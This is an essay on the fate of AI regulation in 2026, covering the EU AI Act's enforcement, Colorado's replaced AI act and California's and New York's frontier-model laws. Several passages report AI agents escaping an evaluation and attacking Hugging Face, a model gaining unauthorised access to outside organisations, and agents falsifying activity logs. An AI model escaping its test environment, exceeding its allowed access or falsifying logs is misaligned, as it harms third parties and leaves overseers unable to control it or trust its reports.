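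Its first difficult cases came from two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, Yicai reported. On 11 September Regnier, the spokesman who had ruled out a pause the year before, called the act "fully enforced" and said the Commission could even recall models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

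The AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these cases, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. If the exemption applies to models that escape during a test, some of the most dangerous incidents would fall outside the act.

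In November the Commission sent further questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which is published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for strict AI rules. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, campaign groups, two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The office had announced no fine by early December, which is not surprising after four months. The first large GDPR fine, €50 million for Google in France, came almost eight months after that law began to apply.

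The AI Office has some advantages over the Irish Data Protection Commission. It supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, so a company cannot choose its regulator by moving its headquarters. A company can appeal against a fine to the Court of Justice, but unlike in Ireland, the appeal does not automatically postpone payment. The 2026 amendment also made the office the main supervisor of many products that companies build on their own models, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines.

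But the AI Office is less independent than the Irish authority. It belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and proposed the delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission's leaders could slow an investigation without amending the act. They also control the office's staff and budget. In the amendment's recitals, legislators urged the Commission to give the office enough permanent experts, but they did not set a number.

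## Colorado's AI Act, repealed before it took effect

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was the closest American counterpart to the EU AI Act, and it also singled out high-risk AI. The EU delayed its high-risk rules but kept most of them, while Colorado postponed its act by five months and then replaced it on 14 May 2026, 47 days before the original was due to take effect. The replacement keeps several rights for individuals but drops the duties to look for and prevent discrimination.

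### What the 2024 act required

The act covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone, such as whether to hire them, lend them money or rent them a home. Developers, which build or sell such systems, and deployers, which use them, would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of characteristics such as age, race or disability.

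"Reasonable care" is a vague standard, so the act listed specific steps, and a court would presume that a company that took them had been careful enough. A deployer had to run a risk management programme and assess each high-risk system for discrimination at least once a year. If it found that a system had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. Developers had to give deployers the information they needed for the assessments. Many deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, as with the Texas law on biometric data.

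Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had founded several internet companies, expressed "reservations" about the act's effect on innovation and competition when he signed it, according to the Colorado radio station KUNC (2026). A month later, he joined Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would enforce the act, and Senator Robert Rodriguez, its main author, in a letter promising to address some of the concerns. They also said they were willing to delay enforcement, according to the IAPP. Companies therefore knew more than a year and a half before the act was due to take effect that all three expected to change it.

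### Two failed rewrites and a postponement

The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that legislators failed to amend the act in the 2025 regular session and that a last-minute attempt to postpone it also failed. Polis then put it on the agenda of a special session in August. In *Colorado's AI Act*, Simon describes four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists.

The hardest question was who should pay when biased software leads an employer to reject someone unlawfully. Some legislators wanted joint and several liability, which would let the victim collect the full amount from either the employer or the developer. On Sunday 24 August, Rodriguez appeared to have a deal with consumer advocates, unions, educators and businesses, but it had collapsed by Monday. According to Denver7, Rodriguez said that "big tech didn't like the deal because they don't like the liability". The Business Software Alliance,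 a trade association, said that the proposal "fell short".

A sponsor has a motive to blame the other side, but *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* also attributes the collapse to opposition from business and technology leaders, and it was published by The Sum & Substance, a news site linked to the state's chamber of commerce. Rodriguez rewrote the bill so that it only delayed the law from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and the Senate passed it 32 to 2.

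Rodriguez told the Senate that the technology industry would rather go back to the 2024 act than accept the compromise, the Kiowa County Press reported. That preference makes more sense if companies expected to get better terms before the act took effect than if they expected to have to obey it.

### Who negotiated the replacement

In October 2025 Polis set up a working group, which met in private. Business and technology groups were often at odds with civil rights and labour groups, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Hospitals, schools and venture capitalists also took part in the wider negotiations, The Gazette (2026) reported. On 17 March 2026 Polis announced that the group had unanimously backed a new framework. The framework removed the audit requirements and focused on telling people when companies used AI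 to make decisions about them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026).

The consumer groups' support for the framework is weak evidence that they thought it better than the 2024 act. In theory they had the stronger position, because the act would start on 30 June without an agreement, but the Senate had just shown, by 32 votes to 2, that it would postpone the act if negotiations failed.

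Rodriguez and other legislators introduced the framework as Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May, twelve days before the session ended. The bill passed by large majorities that included many Republicans.

### The lawsuit and the agreed pause

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April to stop the 2024 act. It argued among other things that the act was too vague and violated free speech by forcing developers to promote the state's views on issues such as racial justice. It also objected that the act's definition of discrimination left out efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which in xAI's view meant that the state approved of some discrimination.

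On 24 April the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that companies would have to adjust their systems' results by race or sex to avoid liability, so the law would cause the discrimination it was meant to prevent. The same objection would apply to American employment law, which since 1971 has restricted hiring tests that affect groups unequally without justification. The court has not ruled on any of these arguments.

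Three days later, a magistrate judge temporarily barred Weiser from enforcing the act. Both sides had agreed to the order, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which reproduces the court's docket, lists their joint motions for the pause. Weiser had also not opposed the Justice Department's entry into the case. The judge reasoned that a pause would save the cost of litigation and would not harm anyone outside the case. The claim about harm is debatable, because the act would have protected job applicants and tenants starting 30 June.

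The order also covers any law that replaced the act in the same session. Weiser may not investigate or penalise violations that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement while the case continues. Read literally, the order permanently shields all companies, not only xAI, from enforcement over violations in that period.

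### The old duties and the new ones

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No new duty, but existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | Dropped |
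| Impact assessments | At least once a year | Dropped |
| Discrimination a deployer discovers | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | Dropped |
| Developers' information for deployers | Includes how they tested for discrimination | Includes known risks and limitations |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Main reasons and the AI system's part in it | Description of the decision and the system's part in it, within 30 days |
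| Correcting personal data | Yes | Yes, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can override the decision |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation until 2030 |

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, regrets the loss of the duty of care, risk programmes, assessments and reports. It also objects that many of the organisations most likely to use such systems are exempt. Insurers that follow a separate state law on algorithms mostly count as complying already, and health providers are largely exempt except as employers.

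Consumer groups did keep a broad definition of the technology. California's rules may not cover a program that ranks job applicants if a manager makes the final choice, but Colorado's law also covers programs that guide or assist a decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The law applies only if the program's output affected the outcome and was more than a trivial factor. It has no exemption for small companies.

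### A rejected applicant under each law

Suppose a 58-year-old applies for a job at a Denver warehouse company. A program gives her a low score, partly because it has wrongly recorded a four-year gap in her employment, and a manager rejects her. Neither she nor the manager knows that the program generally scores older applicants lower.

Under the 2024 act, the company would have had to tell her beforehand that it used such a system. After the rejection, it would have had to give her the main reasons, explain how much the score contributed, and describe the data and its source. She could have corrected the false gap and, if technically feasible, appealed to a person.

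Under the 2026 law, she may see nothing beforehand except a prominent notice beside the online application form. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the company must describe the decision and the program's role in it, but the statute does not expressly require it to give the main reasons. If she asks, the company must name the program and its developer and tell her what kinds of data the program used and where they came from, as far as the developer has supplied this information. She can correct the false gap but cannot demand a different score.

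She can also ask for a human review, which the new law defines more precisely than the old one did. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and not simply accept the program's output. But the company can refuse if a review would not be commercially reasonable, and it might well argue this if it had 5,000 applicants for twenty jobs. The vacancy may also be gone by the time a review takes place.

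Neither law lets her sue over a missing notice or a refused review. She can sue for age discrimination under existing law, and the 2026 law confirms that the developer may also be liable if the company used the program as intended. If a court awards her $100,000 and finds the developer 30% at fault, the developer owes $30,000. If the warehouse company has gone bankrupt, she may never collect the other $70,000, unless existing law already makes the developer liable for the full award. A proposal for joint and several liability, which failed in August 2025, would have let her collect the full award from the developer. The 2026 law does protect her by voiding contracts in which one company agrees to cover the other's liability for its own discrimination.

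To win, though, she would probably need evidence of how the program treats other older applicants, and she sees only her own rejection. The yearly assessment was meant to find patterns of bias and could have led the company to fix the program before she applied. The new law requires developers to pass on the risks they know about, but a developer that has never tested its program for age bias has no known age bias to report.

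### Why the act fell

Loss of power by the law's supporters, which often comes before a repeal, played no part in Colorado. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers throughout, and the act's own author sponsored its replacement. (Rodriguez had to leave the Senate after 2026 because of term limits, so this was also a last chance to shape the result.)

The evidence that lobbying influenced the outcome is strongest for August 2025, when both sides say business opposition ended a deal and led to the delay. Lobbying probably also shaped the replacement, which dropped most of what companies had complained about. But technology companies had to accept some liability for developers, the issue over which the earlier deal had failed.

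Federal pressure came too late to explain the main change. The working group began in October 2025, two months before President Trump criticised the act in an order meant to discourage state AI laws. It had settled on its framework before xAI sued. The order may have made the negotiators more willing to compromise. The lawsuit mainly ensured that Weiser would not enforce the old act if the bill failed.

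Polis was probably more important than either. He asked for changes on the day he signed the act, put it on the special session's agenda and chose the group that rewrote it. He also supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, according to EPIC. Because he could veto bills, the act's supporters could not easily fix its weak points the way they wanted.

The act might have survived a reluctant governor if it had had stronger defenders. It had no dedicated agency, and its only enforcer was among the Democrats who pressed for delay. No business yet depended on assessments for its income, as testing companies do under the EU's medical device rules, and nobody had yet won an appeal or been spared a biased decision because of the act. After the joint letter of June 2024, companies also had little reason to spend money on complying, so few would lose an investment if the act was repealed.

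Congress had done much the same with a tax on expensive employer health plans, which the Affordable Care Act of 2010 scheduled for 2018. Congress postponed the tax to 2020 and then to 2022, and repealed it in 2019 before anyone had paid it. In both cases opponents used the long gap between passage and the start date.

The 2024 act had faults. A company with 60 employees that buys hiring software can hardly test it for bias, since it has few applicants and cannot see how the program works. Legislators could have left the testing to developers, which can test a program once for all their customers, but they removed the duty for everyone instead.

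### The rules and the lawsuit in December 2026

The 2026 law requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. Weiser published a first draft on 11 August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. He revised it in October and held a hearing on 26 October, but had apparently not adopted final rules by early December.

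Under the October draft, the state would presume that a program had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had looked at the program's output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this also applies to a manager who independently reached the same conclusion. That can happen, but a company could rebut the presumption with records of an independent review. Without the presumption, the state would have to prove what the manager was thinking.

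The Chamber also asked for twelve more months after the final rules appear. Weiser had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Two days after the hearing, EPIC reported that it and two other consumer groups had criticized the draft for still leaving companies ways to avoid responsibility.

xAI's case was still open in mid-November, and the docket listed no request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) calculated that xAI had to file one by 11 June, 28 days after Polis signed the replacement. The order's wording is ambiguous, but it more naturally means 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules for the new law. The quiet docket fits that reading.

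If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI would have until 28 January to file, and the court might take months to rule. Companies would have to comply from 1 January, but under the April order the state could not penalise violations until two weeks after the ruling, unless the court changes the order first. Weiser's last term ends in January, so his successor will decide whether to ask the court to change the order. For the first budget year, legislators gave the attorney general's office $46,190 to carry out the law, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

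## California's and New York's frontier AI laws and the attempts to override them

Colorado passed a broad AI act and later replaced it. In California and New York, companies won most of their concessions before the laws were final, and the text of those laws has not changed so far. Both laws cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which only a few companies can afford to develop. The main threat to these laws has been pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

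### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed a bill, SB 1047. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for the most powerful models. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that their models did not cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down and to hire an outside auditor every year.

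OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against the bill, according to The New Republic. Eight of California's members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, calling its concerns "hypothetical", Mission Local reported. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. His objection had some merit, since a small specialised model can also be dangerous. But SB 53, the law he signed a year later, also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

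After the veto, an expert group Newsom had convened recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would decide how to manage the risks of their models and publish their methods, and the state would check their claims. Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow this advice, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that several state bills had moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

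Legislators weakened SB 53 further before passing it. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an amendment that limited the definition of a large developer to companies with more than $100 million in yearly revenue. Legislators later raised this threshold to $500 million. They also dropped one version's requirement for outside audits from 2030. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late changes also reduced the number of employees the law protects as whistleblowers.

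### How New York cut its law to match

New York's legislature passed Assemblyman Alex Bores's RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York governors can sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it early the next year. Governor Kathy Hochul used this practice to bring the act close to SB 53, and signed it in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

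| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as signed and amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Duty to prevent catastrophe | Reasonable care | None beyond the company's own published framework | No release if the risk is unreasonable | None beyond the company's own published framework |
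| Outside audits | Every year | None | None | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

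Both states therefore still require published safety frameworks and incident reports, backed by fines, but dropped the rules that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. New York also cut its fines by 90%. Under California's SB 1047, a developer could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold for large developers.

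The two laws still require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which companies used to do voluntarily, and developers can be fined for misleading the public about whether they comply. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) defends this as a way to collect evidence before writing stricter rules, which might otherwise fit the technology badly. SB 53 served as a model for a law in Illinois.

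### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of a violation. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, and the company had released one such model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without them. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The dispute exposed a weakness in the law, which is that a company that writes its own rules can word them vaguely and then choose the most convenient reading.

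The group's next accusation was easier to check. In May 2026, OpenAI published a new framework that promised to give each model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company then released three models without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control. If a court treated each release as one violation, the fines could reach $3 million.

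The most serious test of SB 53 came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. Most of the law's incident categories require a death or injury. Another covers models that deceive their developers, and the agents had falsified some of their activity logs. But that category applies only outside evaluations designed to provoke deception, and only if the behaviour materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

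Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill probably came closer to doing so, since its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request. But the behaviour also had to raise the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. The bill's yearly audits might have mattered more, because the outside researchers who investigated the attack could look only at what OpenAI let them see and agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

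Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

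*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified. The case supports Dickinson's preference for general law because it covers conduct that SB 53 had missed, though the suit came only after the attack. SB 53 could still matter in court, since California's unfair competition law lets the state sue over violations of other laws.

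It is hard to tell how well other companies comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The state will publish its first summary of incident reports in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025, before either law existed, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in a large budget bill. Everything in such a bill has to concern the federal budget, so a Senate committee made states' access to broadband grants depend on obeying the ban, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The ban offered no federal rules to replace the state ones, and many Republican governors and attorneys general joined Democrats in opposing it. The Senate removed it from the bill on 1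 July by 99 votes to 1.

Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties objected, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congressional leaders left the provision out. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Because an order cannot override state law by itself, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to look for ways to withhold grants or set conflicting federal rules. The Justice Department later joined the case against Colorado's act, but SB 53 remained in force.

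The next proposals offered federal safety rules in exchange for the override. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but would still have let them regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" in a document cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks much like those under SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards.

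In some respects the House draft was stricter than the state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its definition of a reportable incident did not require actual harm, although it left out models that deceive their developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but harmful overall, because it would override so many state laws. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

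By September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill with much stronger safety rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they discussed a duty of care for developers and a federal power to block unsafe models. The bill would have been closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, but it would also have overridden state AI laws.

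In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. After safety groups objected, Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

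By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Trahan, who had supported the three-year freeze in June, sponsored one of them.

Supporters of an override have had to offer more each time. In 2025 they offered no safety rules, in June 2026 they offered published frameworks, and in September they offered a duty of care and a power to block models. This is partly because bills outside the budget process usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans need Democrats, who want safety rules in return. But the December proposals do not settle the matter, because their sponsors are not the people who most want an override, and Congress has passed none of them.

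State laws can also fall in court. Elon Musk's AI company has challenged a separate California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it violates free speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that a judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts still fear an appeals court ruling could threaten transparency laws in general. Most of SB 53's requirements are also about disclosure, so Wiener's shift from liability to transparency, which made the law easier to pass, may also have made it easier to attack on free speech grounds.

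### The case for one national rule

A company trains a frontier model once and sells it in every state, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for the whole country, though people in Ohio can't vote for California's legislators. The federal government also has most of the experts on nuclear and biological weapons, and the intelligence needed to judge whether a model would help someone build one. Ro Khanna, one of the eight members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face attack that he did not regret opposing the bill, because AI is better regulated at the federal level.

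Some safety groups also want a federal law. In a Fortune commentary (2026), a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI argues that developers lack clear legal obligations and federal agencies lack formal direction. The alliance's chief executive had opposed the House draft's override in June. Congress could satisfy both positions by setting a minimum standard and letting states go further.

A minimum standard would not give companies the single set of rules they want. But the cost of following several frontier laws is modest so far, because New York cut back its act to resemble California's. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), California's SB 53 also lets developers report incidents under federal rules instead, if the state finds those rules at least as strict. The objection that state laws conflict is stronger for the many other state rules on AI, such as those on hiring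 or chatbots, which affect far more companies.

The main objection to an override is that Congress rarely returns to a subject quickly. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the House draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. A three-year freeze is also long for this technology, given that ChatGPT was about six months old three years before the draft appeared.

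### Why the industry split

Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047 after legislators amended it, and it endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and, The New Republic reported, asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU's code of practice as complying with California's rules. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attacks on other companies' systems. Musk publicly supported SB 1047, but his company later challenged Colorado's act and California's training data law in court.

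The companies' businesses explain part of this. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so SB 53 required little change from it and made its competitors publish one too. Meta had released models that anyone could download, and a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups that build on such models and feared that liability would make developers stop releasing them. Beliefs probably matter too, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety.

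A split among companies weakens their lobbying campaign. Legislators find it hard to believe that a rule is unworkable when a company bound by it says it can comply. Supporters of the law gain technical advice and money that consumer groups usually lack. Opponents also lose the option of refusing to negotiate, because another company may agree to terms that favor itself. Culpepper described how the British government used similar divisions among banks after the financial crisis.

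Anthropic and OpenAI were still lobbying for opposite kinds of state law in July 2026, according to *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026), a lawyer's summary of reporting by Politico. The companies disagree less about whether the federal government should have the final word. Anthropic's leaked bill would have overridden some state laws, and OpenAI has also called for federal regulation. The industry's division may therefore do more to protect the substance of these rules than to protect the states' power to write them.

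### Money in the 2026 elections

The same division appeared in campaign spending. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta committed about $65 million to its own committees for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future's total and Meta's commitment together were more than nine times that amount.

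Individual donors did not always follow their company's leaders. Mission Local reported that Wiener, who ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars given by employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Democrats' victory in the November midterms is weak evidence about the effect of this money. Committees on both sides of the AI debate supported candidates from both parties, and they had good reason to choose likely winners, who would remember the help. Their advertisements were often about subjects other than AI. Leading the Future made Bores its first target when he ran for Congress, but it attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration authorities, rather than his AI law.

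The committees may influence legislators more through the threat of spending than through the result of any one race. If so, fewer politicians should propose strict AI rules. The opposite happened in the weeks after the election, when the main proposals in Congress left stronger state laws in place. This fits the finding of Baumgartner and colleagues that the side with more money does not win much more often. The money may still have had an effect, since without it Congress might have passed a strict law already.

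### Whether the early concessions helped SB 53 survive

SB 53 arguably survived its first year because legislators had weakened it. Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill, so he had no reason to seek changes to the weaker one. Colorado's governor, by contrast, asked for changes to his state's law on the day he signed it. Companies could comply with SB 53 mainly by publishing documents they already had, so they would have gained little from campaigning to repeal it, and doing so would have looked bad after the attack on Hugging Face.

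But the number of companies a law covers may matter more than how much it requires of them. Colorado's act applied to employers, landlords, hospitals and schools, and many of them lobbied to change it. SB 53's main duties apply to a handful of rich developers, at least one of which supported the law. Legislators might therefore have kept the audits without creating many new opponents, if they also kept the $500 million revenue threshold.

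One year is also a short test, since most of the weakening of the Dodd-Frank Act began seven years after it passed, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. The attack in July drew so much attention to AI safety that even a stricter law might have survived 2026.

A weak law can also serve as a base for a stronger one. On 7 December, California legislators introduced several bills on frontier AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, expects one, by Bauer-Kahan and the Assembly's speaker, to bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Another would limit the computing power developers may use for AI research, which could slow the development of new models. Companies that accepted SB 53 because it cost them little may fight these bills, and Newsom's successor, who takes office in January, will decide whether to sign any that pass.

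## What separates the rules that lasted from those that were hollowed out

SB 53 may have survived its first year partly because it requires little of companies, but more demanding laws can last too. Illinois's biometric privacy law has cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars, and its central requirement, that they get people's consent, has stood for eighteen years.

The table compares nine laws as they stood in December 2026, treating the AI Act's high-risk duties as a separate law. An organised beneficiary is a group that earns money from a law or has a legal role under it. A shift of power means the parties behind a law lost ground before the main attempt to change it.

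| | Dodd-Frank | EU medical devices | EU sustainability | Illinois biometrics | California privacy | GDPR | EU high-risk AI | Colorado AI | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already applied | Mostly | Partly | Barely | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Own agency | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Few ready | No | No |
| Right to sue | Rarely | No | EU rules dropped | Yes | Data breaches | If harmed | No | No | No |
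| Court or constitutional backing | No | No | No | Broad rulings | Limits on amendment | EU Charter | No | No | No |
| Waited for standards, rules or checkers | At first | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Organised beneficiaries | Few | Testing companies | Auditors | Trial lawyers | Few | Privacy groups | Not yet | Not yet | Few |
| Divided industry | Little | Little | Yes | No | No | Little | Little | Little | Yes |
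| Shift of power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result: text | Loosened | Cuts pending | Cut | Damages limited | Strengthened | Unchanged so far | Mostly kept | Replaced | Unchanged |
| Result: date | Some rules late | Delayed | Delayed | Kept | Some rules late | Kept | Delayed | Delayed | Kept |
| Result: scope | Fewer banks | Kept so far | Far fewer companies | Kept | Agency rules narrowed | Kept so far | Slightly cut | Still broad | Kept |
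| Result: enforcement | Cut sharply | Old certificates still valid | Barely begun | Strong | Active | Slow, fines unpaid | Not begun | Paused | No case yet |

The GDPR, SB 53 and the privacy laws of Illinois and California have kept the most text and scope, and all four had begun to apply before the main attempt to change them. Colorado's act and most of the sustainability duties lost the most, and they had not yet begun to apply. Timing may explain only part of this difference, because a rule that companies cannot yet follow is likely both to start late and to need amending. Dodd-Frank is the exception. Most of it had applied for years before it was weakened, but regulators could loosen much of it without Congress.

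### How well the five explanations do

Capture theory predicts that companies will get costly rules weakened no matter who governs. It fits Colorado best, where Democrats held control throughout and companies still escaped the duties they most disliked. Illinois counts against the theory. Companies there backed one bill after another to weaken the biometric law, and the only large concession they won was a limit on repeated damages.

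The Illinois law is also the strongest example of policy feedback, because trial lawyers earned money from the law and defended it. The sustainability directives are the hardest case for that theory to explain, because legislators cut them even though several large companies had spent money on complying and asked the Commission not to reopen the rules.

Insulation theory fits California's privacy law well. Legislators began to loosen the 2018 act within a year, but they have mostly added protections since voters restricted amendments in 2020. The theory fits the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau poorly, because the bureau's drafters insulated it from Congress but not from its own director.

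Public attention helps explain why the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models survived in 2023, when ChatGPT was constantly in the news, and why legislators added a ban on "nudifier" apps in 2026. But after Silicon Valley Bank failed, Congress left the higher size threshold alone and regulators never finished their stricter capital rule, even though bank failures dominated the news for weeks.

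The idea that laws are weakened when their supporters lose power closely fits Dodd-Frank but does not fit Colorado. It fits the European cases only loosely, because the 2024 shift to the right was followed by deep cuts to the sustainability directives but, so far, no change to the GDPR.

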